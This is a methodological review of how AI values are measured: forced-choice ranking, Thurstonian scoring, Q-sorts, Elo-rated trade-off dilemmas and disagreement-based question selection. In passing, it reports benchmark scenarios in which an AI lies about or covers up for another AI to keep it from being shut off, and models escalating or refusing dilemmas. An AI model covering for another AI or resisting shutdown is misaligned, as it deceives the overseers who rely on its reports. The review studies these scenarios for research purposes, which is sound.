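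1. Break each ranking into pairs. A model that ranks honesty first, security second and tradition third has chosen honesty over security, honesty over tradition, and security over tradition. A block of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three statements give three pairs and four give six.

2. Assume that each statement has a hidden appeal to the respondent, called its utility:

   utility = m + λθ + e

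Here θ is the respondent's level on the value the statement measures, λ is the strength of the link between that value and the statement, m is the statement's general appeal, and e covers everything specific to that statement and respondent.

3. Assume that the respondent picks the statement with the higher utility. If e has variance s², the probability of choosing statement 1 over statement 2 is:

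   Φ((m₁ − m₂ + λ₁θ₁ − λ₂θ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

   Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal curve, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is 84 per cent.

4. Use the choices of many respondents to estimate the properties of the statements and how the values correlate.

5. For each respondent, find the set of levels that best explains all of that respondent's choices, given how common each combination of levels is.

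These steps don't force a respondent's levels to add up to a fixed total, so a respondent can be above average on all of them. The average is taken over the respondents used in step 4, so the score is normative only relative to that group.

Choices between values can reveal how high both values are, but only with the right questions. Suppose an honesty statement and a tradition statement are equally appealing in general, each with a λ of 0.8 and an s² of 0.36. Model A has levels of 1 on honesty and 0 on tradition, and model B has levels of 2 and 1. Both models choose the honesty statement 83 per cent of the time, because this pair measures only the difference between the two levels, which is 1 for each model.

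Suppose we replace the tradition statement with one that expresses the opposite, such as "I see no point in keeping old customs". Its λ is −0.8, and subtracting a negative number turns the difference into a sum. Model A's levels add up to 1, so it still chooses the honesty statement 83 per cent of the time. Model B's levels add up to 3, so it chooses the honesty statement 99.8 per cent of the time. If some pairs measure the difference and others measure the sum, we can work out both levels.

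Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested how much this matters in their 2011 simulations, which used 1,000 invented respondents and 12 statements per trait. These are the correlations between the estimated levels and the true ones:

| Design | All statements worded in the same direction | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two traits with a correlation of 0.5, in pairs | about 0.35 | about 0.87 |
| Two unrelated traits, in pairs | about 0.6 | about 0.87 |
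| Five traits, in pairs | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Five traits, in blocks of three | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Five traits, in blocks of four | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Larger blocks yield more information from the same statements, since 60 statements give 30 comparisons in pairs and 90 in blocks of four. More traits also help, because a respondent is then more likely to have similar levels on some of them, and comparisons between similar levels are more informative. Positive correlations between traits reduce the information when all the statements are keyed in the same direction. This is a problem for a benchmark on which some models endorse every value more strongly than others do, because that pattern produces positive correlations.

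Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019) argue in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models* that mixing the directions within a block defeats the purpose of the format, which is to stop respondents from simply picking the statement that sounds best. If a block contains "I keep my promises" and "I see no point in helping strangers", nearly every respondent will choose the first because it obviously sounds better, and the block will contribute almost no information. The simulations with mixed directions don't account for this, so their high correlations are probably inflated.

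Bürkner and colleagues ran simulations in which every block contained statements worded in the same direction. With up to five traits, the scores remained partly ipsative and too inaccurate for comparing people, but with 30 traits they were accurate. Schwartz's theory has ten values, or 19 in its refined version, and both numbers fall between five and 30.

Evidence from a real questionnaire suggests that a number in that range can be enough for some purposes. The work questionnaire that the call-centre operators took has 16 traits and only positively worded statements. In a separate sample, 610 people rated each statement, then chose the statements most and least like themselves in each of 32 blocks of four. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares standardised the trait scores and averaged them for each person. The averages from the ratings ran from −1.56 to 1.44. Ipsative scoring of the choices reduced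 that range to −0.13 to 0.12, while Thurstonian IRT scoring of the same choices restored most of it, from −1.22 to 1.03.

Thurstonian scoring improved the ranking of people on a single trait much less. For the typical trait, ipsative scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings, and Thurstonian scores at 0.70. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares conclude that there is no reason to keep ipsative scoring, but in this data set the gain was slight for someone who only wants to know which respondents rank highest on security.

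The method is hard to apply to language models because it needs hundreds of respondents to estimate the properties of the statements, and most value benchmarks test between ten and forty models. Asking each model the same blocks repeatedly doesn't add respondents. Researchers could use estimates from human respondents, but a statement may not relate to a value in the same way for a model. They could also have each model play many characters to get enough respondents, but the scores would then describe the characters rather than the model.

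### Statements that sound equally good

The strongest practical argument for ranking is that models tend to give the socially approved answer. If every statement in a block sounds equally good, no answer is more approved than the others. Two studies have tried such blocks with language models, but both used questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) rather than on values.

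*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all now old, on 120 short statements, 24 for each of five traits. The models first rated how socially desirable each statement was from 1 to 10, and Li and colleagues used the median rating as its desirability score. They then grouped the statements, in five different ways, into blocks of three from different traits with scores no more than two points apart. Each model ranked the statements within every block, with the statements presented in all six possible orders. For comparison, each model also rated the statements one at a time on a 7-point scale, ten times.

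Li and colleagues report a consistency index for each format:

| Model | Ranking | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Ranking seems far more consistent for every model except GLM-4. But the two columns come from different formulas and measure different things.

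For rankings, the index measures the share of the six presentations in which the model put each pair of statements in a block in their more common order. If a model put one statement above the other five times out of six, that pair scores 0.83. The more common order must occur at least three times out of six, so the index can't fall below 0.5. A model that always repeated the order it was shown would score 0.5, and one that ranked the statements at random would average about 0.66. GLM-4's 0.78 is therefore closer to random ranking than to perfect consistency.

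For ratings, the index compares statements that describe a trait with statements that describe its opposite, after reversing the latter:

consistency = 1 − (gap between the two averages / 7)

A model that rates every statement 7 gets the lowest possible score, 0.14. A model that rates everything 4 gets a perfect 1, because 4 stays 4 when reversed. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.33 implies an average gap of 4.7 points, as one would expect from a model that agrees with nearly everything, or disagrees with nearly everything, whatever the wording. That is a serious fault, but it isn't instability, because the model could have given the same ratings all ten times.

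Real differences within a trait can also lower the rating index. Cautiousness and self-efficacy both count towards conscientiousness, but all the statements on cautiousness describe its opposite, while all those on self-efficacy describe the trait itself. A model that is confident but not cautious would therefore look inconsistent. A fair comparison would apply one standard to both formats, such as how well each model's trait scores from one half of the statements match its scores from the other half.

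Li and colleagues also conclude that ranking better captures differences between models, but in their own example it reduced a difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings set it clearly apart from the other five models, while its rankings were closer to theirs. Li and colleagues suggest that the rating prompt introduced measurement error. This is plausible, and if they are right, ranking improved the measurement by removing a false difference.

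The rankings did separate the traits within each model more clearly. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost tied on ratings, but conscientiousness came out well ahead on rankings for most models. This makes the profiles less flat, but it doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. If all six put conscientiousness first, the format may even have made them look more alike. The two formats also use different units, so a wider spread on a chart for one format is weak evidence that it distinguishes models better. Testing that would require comparing the variance between models with the error variance in each format.

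The scoring also calls for caution. Li and colleagues did not use Thurstonian IRT. They gave 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, reversing the points for statements that describe the opposite of a trait. Extraversion scored low to moderate on ratings and much lower on rankings. They interpret the lower score as closer to what the models are really like, since language models have no social lives. But consistently ranking conscientiousness higher lowers the scores of other traits, so extraversion could fall to the bottom of the rankings without any change in how well its statements fit the model.

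When a model ranked all three statements equally, Li and colleagues regenerated the answer until the model gave a proper ranking. Those ties may have been the most accurate answers available. Li and colleagues acknowledge that repeated prompting may affect how authentic the results are, especially for statements such as "insult people" that trigger a model's safeguards.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, ran a more careful test with newer models, Thurstonian scoring and much more closely matched statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability on a 9-point scale, and an optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements from different traits. Ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18 points.

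Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented characters, each with a known personality profile. Each model rated the 60 statements one by one and compared the two statements in each pair. It did both tasks once when told to answer as honestly as possible and once when told to make a really good impression. For each format, the difference between the scores under the two instructions shows how easily a respondent can make itself look good.

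The instruction to impress moved all 45 rating scores (nine models on five traits) significantly in the desirable direction, but only 4 of the 45 comparison scores moved significantly. This is strong evidence that matched pairs reduce the effect of a deliberate attempt to look good. The other 41 comparison scores may also have moved, since with 50 characters and a correction for so many tests, a shift has to reach about half a standard deviation to count as significant. Okada and colleagues note that some models still showed a non-negligible shift.

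A format that measured nothing would also resist faking, so Okada and colleagues compared the scores that models produced under the honest instruction with the profiles of the characters they were assigned to play. Most of the comparative scores had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the assigned profiles, but ratings often correlated more strongly. The design may explain part of this gap, since each model gave 60 ratings and only 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings for recovering a character under honest conditions, and matched comparisons when the conditions encourage a model to give flattering answers.

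The comparisons used a 7-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". A graded answer carries more information than a plain choice, but it reintroduces an ambiguous midpoint. A model that answered 4, the midpoint, to all 30 pairs under both instructions would show no faking. Comparing its answers with the assigned profiles would show that they were uninformative, but an ordinary value benchmark has no assigned profiles.

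It is also unclear how far the results apply to score compression, because Okada and colleagues measured how much each model's scores moved under instruction, not how well the format separated models. If models tend towards the approved answer even without an instruction, as the near-identical ratings on many benchmarks suggest, then matched pairs should show differences that ratings miss. This could be tested by giving the nine models the same 30 pairs without asking them to play characters.

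Matching statements on desirability raises a problem for value tests that personality tests mostly avoid. When someone claims to be tidy because tidiness sounds good, desirability distorts the answer. But judging kindness more desirable than wealth comes close to valuing kindness more, so matching statements that models find equally desirable removes many of the priorities that models share. A matched test could show that one model leans towards security and another towards self-direction, while hiding that both put benevolence far above power. That is acceptable in a test meant to separate models, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know a model's priorities.

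The choice of judges matters for the same reason. In both studies, language models that later took the test also rated the statements. Bürkner and colleagues point out that desirability also depends on the situation, since talkativeness is more of an asset in a salesperson than in an auditor. Statements about obedience might match in desirability when the model acts as a customer-service agent but not when it advises a teenager.

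### Ranking instruments for values

Forced-choice questionnaires have been used to measure people's values for decades. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares mention the Survey of Interpersonal Values, whose revised manual dates from 1976. Such questionnaires are still rare for language models.

One simple candidate is best-worst scaling, in which a respondent sees a small set of options and picks the best and the worst. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) describes the method with language models as judges of old texts about animals. Sets of four are efficient because two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The score is:

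score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Best-worst scaling could measure values by showing a model four value statements at a time and asking which is most and which is least important to it. Suppose each of ten values appears in eight sets. A value that the model picks as most important five times and as least important once scores (5 − 1) / 8, or 0.5. The model makes one pick of each kind in every set, so the ten scores always add up to zero. The method is therefore ipsative and has all the limits on comparing models that come with a constant total. Eight appearances also allow only 17 different scores, from −1 to 1 in steps of an eighth, which makes small differences between models hard to detect.

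Ranking seems to produce more consistent judgements than rating when models assess texts. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a test in which several models scored 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, from −10 to 10, according to how strongly the text expressed or opposed the value. One model sometimes gave a text a strongly positive score when another gave it a strongly negative one, and rewording the prompt changed the results. Ranking the texts instead reduced the variation between models and between prompts, and agreed better with human labels.

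This is encouraging for software that labels the values in a model's free-text answers. But the models in that test were judging texts, and judges of the same text should agree. When models are the respondents, a format that reduces the variation between them may remove noise, or it may remove the differences the benchmark is meant to measure.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Q-sort, a method from psychology in which people sort statements into columns of fixed size. It uses 140 statements covering Schwartz's 19 refined values. The nine columns are scored from −4 to +4 and hold 8 statements at each extreme and 28 in the middle. Human participants sorted the statements by hand, while each of the 12 models listed all 140 from highest to lowest priority and software filled the columns from that list.

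A Q-sort rules out both a flat profile and a ceiling. Even if a model would rate forty statements as equally vital, only eight can score +4. The fixed columns also give every model's 140 scores the same standard deviation, 2.14, even if the model sorts the statements at random. The spread within a profile is therefore no evidence that the model has priorities, and testing for them requires checking whether the order repeats across sorts.

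Zheng and colleagues ran each model ten times at each of two temperature settings. These are the average correlations between the column scores from different runs at temperature 0, for six of the models:

| Model | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 |

Repeatability has little to do with how capable a model is. Qwen3 8B, a small model, gave identical sorts every time at both temperatures. In a task this long, identical sorts also don't necessarily reflect a model's values, because a model that just copied out the statements in the order it received them would produce the same sort every time if that order stayed the same.

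Rewording the prompt had a far larger effect than repeating it. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, using three runs for each wording. The average rankings under different wordings had a correlation of only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Random variation between runs can't account for this. With a correlation of 0.47 between single runs, two averages of three runs each should correlate at about 0.73 if the wording made no difference:

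3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) ≈ 0.73

GPT-5.1 was the least repeatable of the twelve, so other models might give more stable rankings. Sorting 140 statements is also an unusually large task, since a full ranking implies 9,730 comparisons between pairs. Blocks of three or four statements would involve far fewer comparisons at a time. But the result is a reason for caution with any ipsative instrument, because the format always returns a complete and well-spread ranking, even when a slightly different prompt would have produced an almost unrelated one.

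Zheng and colleagues also compared the models with 35 people from 22 countries, whose sorts fell into three broad outlooks: "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". Across the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the average ranking typically had a correlation of just 0.14 with the outlook it matched best, and the highest correlation was 0.33. The models might have priorities unlike those of any group in this small sample. Given how much GPT-5.1's ranking depended on the wording, it is at least as likely that some of the rankings reflect little stable preference.

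Their main measure of similarity to people doesn't resolve this, because it derives the structure of a model's values from differences between its ten runs. The measure is undefined for models that give identical answers in every run, and GPT-5.1, the least repeatable model, had the highest score on one of the measure's two versions at temperature 0. A more direct test of whether the Q-sort separates models would match their average rankings across different wordings of the prompt, as Huang, Lu and Cai matched profiles across languages.

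## Trade-off items: setting one value against another

On a rating scale, a model can give both honesty and privacy 7 out of 7. In a trade-off item, serving one value means giving up some of another. Each option has something in its favor, so models have no approved answer to converge on, and the choice shows which value a model puts first in that situation. Ranking formats also set values against each other, but usually as general statements that a model can endorse without giving anything up.

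### Turning "Is honesty important?" into a dilemma

Suppose an AI assistant manages the leave calendar for an office. Ana has told it in confidence that she will be away next week for medical reasons. Her colleague Ben asks the assistant whether Ana's leave is medical. If it answered truthfully, Ana would lose some of her privacy.

This draft lets the assistant avoid the trade-off by saying that it doesn't discuss other people's leave, which is honest and also protects Ana. Most models would probably say that, and the item would have the same ceiling as the question it replaced. The writer can fix this by adding that everyone in the office knows the assistant says "no" when the answer is no. Ben will then take a refusal as a yes, so the assistant can protect Ana only by lying.

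The writer also has to choose the stakes. The table shows how often three invented models tell Ben the truth, depending on the reason for Ana's leave.

| Reason for the leave | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental check-up | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Knee operation | 95% | 60% | 35% |
| Fertility treatment | 85% | 15% | 80% |
| Psychiatric care | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| Addiction treatment | 10% | 2% | 70% |

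Models A and B look the same when the item mentions a dental check-up, but they are 70 points apart when it mentions fertility treatment. Model B switches from truth to lying somewhere between the knee operation and fertility treatment, and model A switches one step later. The stakes work like difficulty in item response theory, in that an item separates two models best when its stakes lie between their switching points. If the stakes are too low or too high for every model, the scores bunch together again, even though the conflict is real.

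Model C has no switching point because its answers go up and down as the secret becomes more sensitive. Its average, 60 per cent, is close to model A's 66, so publishing only averages would hide the difference.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests nine models in three simulated jobs, raising one quantity in each job in five steps. In a sales job, for example, the price of an upgrade for a confused elderly customer rises from a small fee to half the customer's monthly pension. A model may give the same answer at every step or change it at some threshold, but it should not switch back and forth.

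They also worded every situation in five ways without changing any relevant fact. In the most extreme case, rewording alone shifted how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points, so a switching point found with one wording may disappear with another.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) uses money to scale the stakes, in dilemmas where honesty costs between $1,000 and $100,000. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. Models favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time when they had to answer at once, and tended to favour it less as the cost rose. They became more honest when they could reason first, and rewording the dilemma reversed dishonest answers far more often than honest ones. The cost at which a model gives up honesty therefore depends partly on the wording of the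 dilemma and on whether the model can reason before answering.

A model may only partly switch from one choice to the other as the trade-off changes. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied how many lives an action would save and how many would be lost. In written dilemmas, most models became much more willing to act as the trade-off improved. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 10 per cent when acting would save one life for every ten lost to 60 per cent when it would save ten for every one lost. When the models saw the dilemmas as images, their answers often depended much less on the numbers.

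### LitmusValues and AIRiskDilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the AIRiskDilemmas collection, which Mahajan and colleagues used to study neutral answers. Its scoring method, LitmusValues, covers 16 values drawn from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

The dilemmas began as 1,040 short questions from an existing safety test, such as whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep it from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten dilemmas in different settings, with instructions to make them realistic and hard to decide. Chiu and colleagues randomly chose 3,000 of these dilemmas. Claude also listed the values supporting each of the two actions and sorted them into the 16 classes.

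In one dilemma, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI has overstated how well an experimental medicine works. Reporting this serves truthfulness, while covering it up serves cooperation and also protection, because terminally ill children will die without the medicine. If the model reports the problem, it puts truthfulness above both other values.

Chiu and colleagues turn these wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In its standard form, the system first predicts the result from the current ratings:

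expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

It then adjusts the rating:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose truthfulness has a rating of 1,200 and protection 1,000. The formula gives truthfulness a 76 per cent chance of winning. If K is 32, a win adds 8 points to truthfulness's rating and a loss takes away 24. Protection's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The value with the highest final rating gets rank 1.

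The dilemmas produced very different value rankings from direct questions. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, privacy ranked 14th of 16 for both models, but it ranked first for both in the dilemmas.

The leading models of the time also differed on some values. All ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed it 10th and 11th. Asking the models whether care is important would hardly have shown this difference. In one dilemma, an AI that is supposed to grade only the technique of a student's essay notices a hidden cry for help about the student's home life. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it, and the other two did not.

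There is some evidence that such differences carry over to other tests. Across 28 models, safety scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the rating for privacy and −0.48 with the rating for care. Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance. But Elo ratings are ipsative, so a higher privacy rating in safer models lowers their ratings for other values. The result for care therefore doesn't show that caring makes a model less safe.

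With the prompt that Chiu and colleagues publish, a model's answering habits may also affect its scores. "Action 1" means doing what the question proposes and "Action 2" means not doing it. In several of their examples, the proposal is to hide or play down the truth. A model that tends to choose "Action 2" would gain points for truthfulness whatever its priorities, unless the researchers also reversed the questions.

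### Answering outside the two options

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2025) introduces ConflictScope, which generates scenarios that set two values from a chosen list against each other. It compares the choices models make between fixed options with what they do when they answer freely. Mahajan and colleagues report that models that answered freely shifted from "protective" values, such as avoiding harm, to "personal" ones, such as the user's autonomy. A plausible reason is that two labelled options make the conflict obvious and encourage a cautious choice, while in an ordinary conversation the model responds mainly to the user's request. If so, a multiple-choice benchmark could make models look more cautious and more alike than they are in use.

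Liu and colleagues also told models which order of values to follow. This improved the match between the models' behaviour and that order by about 23 per cent for a list of three values, but by only about 4 per cent for six. Models evidently have difficulty applying a long list of priorities to particular cases.

Hard dilemmas can also bring back non-answers. Many models chose "equal" or "depends" on AIRiskDilemmas when those options were available. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six models pass a decision to someone else. On dilemmas from Moral Machine, a collection about whom a self-driving car should spare, they did so in 68 to 100 per cent of cases. Content filters blocked so many requests to GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini that the study excluded both. A benchmark that replaces easy questions with dilemmas may therefore avoid a ceiling effect but produce more refusals and neutral answers.

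Offering a compromise is a more constructive way to avoid choosing between two values. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas: a compromise between the original options and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots and the rest from AIRiskDilemmas. People wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

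| Who chose | Chose a new option written by people | Chose a new option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

When GPT-5 wrote the new options, the models chose one of the original two only 18 per cent of the time. This is a problem for a value benchmark. A model that always takes the compromise may be the better adviser, but its choices don't show which value it would give up.

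The table also shows that people chose the new options about equally often whoever had written them, while models chose them twice as often when GPT-5 had written them. The gap was about 41 points for the open-weight models too, so GPT-5 favouring its own work can't fully explain it. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues don't claim that authorship caused the gap. But if models do share a preference for model-written text, they may choose the same option because of how it reads, and their scores will match for a reason unrelated to values.

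### Who decides what a dilemma is about?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AIRiskDilemmas scenarios, labelled the values at stake and sorted those values into classes. What that model treats as a balanced conflict therefore shapes the whole benchmark, which ranks the values of other Claude models. The dilemmas are only in English, and Chiu and colleagues warn that the scenarios and the list of values may lean towards Western ideas.

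Human raters checked 150 of the dilemmas. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that a value strongly supports its action, the average rating was 4.25. This is some evidence that the labels fit their actions, but a label that fits one action well can also fit the other.

One of their own examples has this problem. An AI must decide whether to play down the dangers of another AI that may be harmful but also provides healthcare to vulnerable people. Claude listed protection as a reason for playing down the dangers, because patients need the service, and for reporting them, because the AI could hurt people later. Either action serves protection in one way and sacrifices it in another, so a model's choice can't be used to measure how much weight it gives protection.

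Related values are also hard to separate. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which includes a conflict between honesty and privacy, defines honesty partly as transparency about uncertainty and acknowledges that honesty and transparency overlap. The dilemma about Ana's leave has a similar weakness. A model that lies to Ben may be protecting her privacy, but it may also be sparing her distress or keeping a promise of confidence. If it also lies when Ana has said she wouldn't mind Ben knowing, privacy is a poor explanation. Several versions of an item, each removing one possible reason for the answer, provide better evidence than a single label.

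### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking of 16 values gives their order but not the distances between them. If privacy's Elo rating is 3 points above that of truthfulness, privacy should win 50.4 per cent of their conflicts under the Elo formula. If it is 200 points above, it should win 76 per cent. Privacy ranks first and truthfulness second in both cases, so two models with the same ranking can behave quite differently. Two models can also behave almost identically even though their rankings swap two closely rated values.

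A single ranking also averages across situations in which a model may rank values differently. Chiu and colleagues calculated separate ratings for each value when people were affected and when other AI systems were affected. Across ten models, justice ranked an average of 6.9 places higher when people were affected, and privacy 5.9 places higher.

Some models may have no consistent order of values because their choices are circular, like some of those Chawla and colleagues found. Elo would still rank three values in such a circle, but their ratings would be nearly equal and their order would depend on chance.

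Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such circles. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using short descriptions of violations of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and protection from physical harm. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity with the two wrongs presented in both orders. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and read the models' probabilities for the first word of the answer.

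In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about 0.24 per cent of sets would fit a ranking. But the preferences were often weak. The model gave the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least 90 per cent in every pair in only 8 sets.

The rankings were also unstable. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. Position bias might have created some of the rankings. If the pairs all follow the order of one list, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce that list as a perfect ranking.

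When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, four of the five models now had a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the model's own 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues call the shared hierarchy an artefact of averaging.

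That may be too harsh, since averaging over both orders is the usual way to cancel position bias, and what remains could be a weak but real tendency. The result is still a warning about score compression, because models whose answers varied a great deal from one set to the next looked almost identical after averaging.

### Ten models on a questionnaire and in conflicts

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of item in the same ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3.7-Max. The models first rated how similar they were to the people described in the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, then gave advice on conflicts between values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

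The researchers chose 12 pairs of opposing values and wrote three situations for each pair, one public, one professional and one personal. GPT-4o turned each of the 36 situations into five detailed stories. The models wrote open-ended replies about what the person in each story should do and why. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 6, how closely each reply resembled one from someone guided by each of the two values. The researchers centred both profiles before comparing them, so a change in a value's score is relative to the other nine values.

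| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflict | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Stimulation and hedonism each moved in the same direction in seven models, while the models split evenly on achievement and security. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that models express broad ideals on a questionnaire and more practical priorities when they have to resolve a conflict.

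The questionnaire may explain part of the change. Models were instructed to judge each portrait against the behavioural guidelines they were trained to follow. This makes it natural to agree with a portrait of someone who thinks people should follow rules, which could have inflated conformity scores. The tradition items include being devout, which a language model can hardly claim to be, so tradition scores had plenty of room to rise.

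The scoring also weakens the conflict between values, because GPT-4o rated the two values separately and a reply that recommended a compromise could score well on both. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues demanded an immediate choice and forbade compromise, the profile changed again, with security rising and hedonism falling in all ten models. The "practical priorities" from the first set of conflicts therefore partly result from letting the models answer freely.

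Zhang, Xiao and colleagues list each model's scores in the conflicts, and these are close together. The ten models differ by only 0.38 points on universalism. The widest gap is 1.12 points, between Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2 on conformity, and these two profiles still correlate at 0.93. The values differ much more, from an average of −1.7 for power to +2.1 for benevolence. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues do not report whether the models differ more from each other in conflicts than on the questionnaire.

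Some of the conflicts may be too easy. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, in some versions with a heart attack. Achievement and benevolence conflict here, but hardly any model will advise the athlete to keep running, because the stakes are far above the level at which every model switches from favoring achievement to favoring benevolence.

### Do models differ more on dilemmas?

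The most direct comparison suggests that models may differ less on trade-off items than on questionnaires. The ten models that Huang, Qin and colleagues tested had nearly identical profiles on dilemmas from Reddit, even though three language models had first screened out posts that seemed too simple. The same ten models agreed less closely on the Schwartz questionnaire, where correlations were above 0.85 for pairs without Gemini 2.5 Pro and lower for pairs with it.

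Noise could account for much of the difference between the two tests. The questionnaire is far shorter, and rewording the prompt changed its scores by an average of 9.3 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for the dilemmas. Errors of that size lower the correlations between questionnaire profiles even if the models have the same priorities. The result therefore doesn't prove that the dilemmas compressed real differences between models, and it is no evidence that they revealed new ones.

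The dilemmas are also not strict trade-off items, because an action can express one value without sacrificing much of another. For example, the separated mother who proposes a meeting with her son's father gives up little that matters to her.

Models can disagree strongly when the conflict is sharper. They disagreed over care in AIRiskDilemmas, and model families also diverged in the stress test of developers' specifications. Setting two approved values against each other can produce such disagreement, but only if the stakes are set where models choose differently. Writers can rarely tell in advance where that is, so some researchers keep only the scenarios on which models have already disagreed.

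## Selecting questions because models disagree on them

To tell models apart, a researcher can ask several of them a large pool of questions and keep only the questions they answer differently. Machine-learning researchers have chosen training examples this way since the early 1990s, under the name "query by committee". The method removes easy questions automatically, because every model answers them alike.

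Models with similar total scores can still disagree on many questions. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that models with comparable accuracy on two collections of hard exam questions disagreed on 16 to 66 per cent of the items. The same can happen with values. Suppose one model always chooses honesty over loyalty at work and loyalty over honesty at home, while another does the reverse. If half the questions are about work and half about home, both score 50 per cent for honesty although they never agree. Selecting questions on which they disagree won't separate their scores, because the disagreements still cancel in the average, so the results for work and home have to be reported separately.

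An earlier method, in *Raising the Bar* (2024), adapts the test to one model at a time. After each answer, software uses the information formula from item response theory to pick the question that should reveal most about that model. The method needs an answer key because its score measures how well the model conforms to human values, whereas comparing models with each other needs no key.

### How AdAEM finds its questions

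*AdAEM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, automates the search. It starts from 1,535 general topics phrased as questions, such as whether we need a better migration policy. Of these, 704 come from a collection of arguments on controversial issues and 831 from psychological questionnaires. The software then repeats five steps.

1. Pick a topic. Each topic has a running average of the scores its questions have earned, plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the software has tried it. The topic with the highest total goes next, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first one that does well.

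2. Write new questions. A language model sees the topic's best questions so far, with their scores, and adds a specific fact about a country, a law or an event. One resulting question asks whether German-style limits on campaign finance can reduce the influence of private wealth, compared with unlimited American contributions. The software discards near-duplicates.

3. Estimate the values in each model's answer. Every model in a panel answers yes, no or neutral and gives three main points with reasons. GPT-4o mini then decides which of the ten Schwartz values those points express.

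4. Score the question. It scores well if the models express different values from each other, and if those values don't simply repeat the ones in the question.

5. Rewrite the question. A language model sees the answers and the score, suggests improvements and produces a new version. Rewriting continues as long as each version gains enough over the last.

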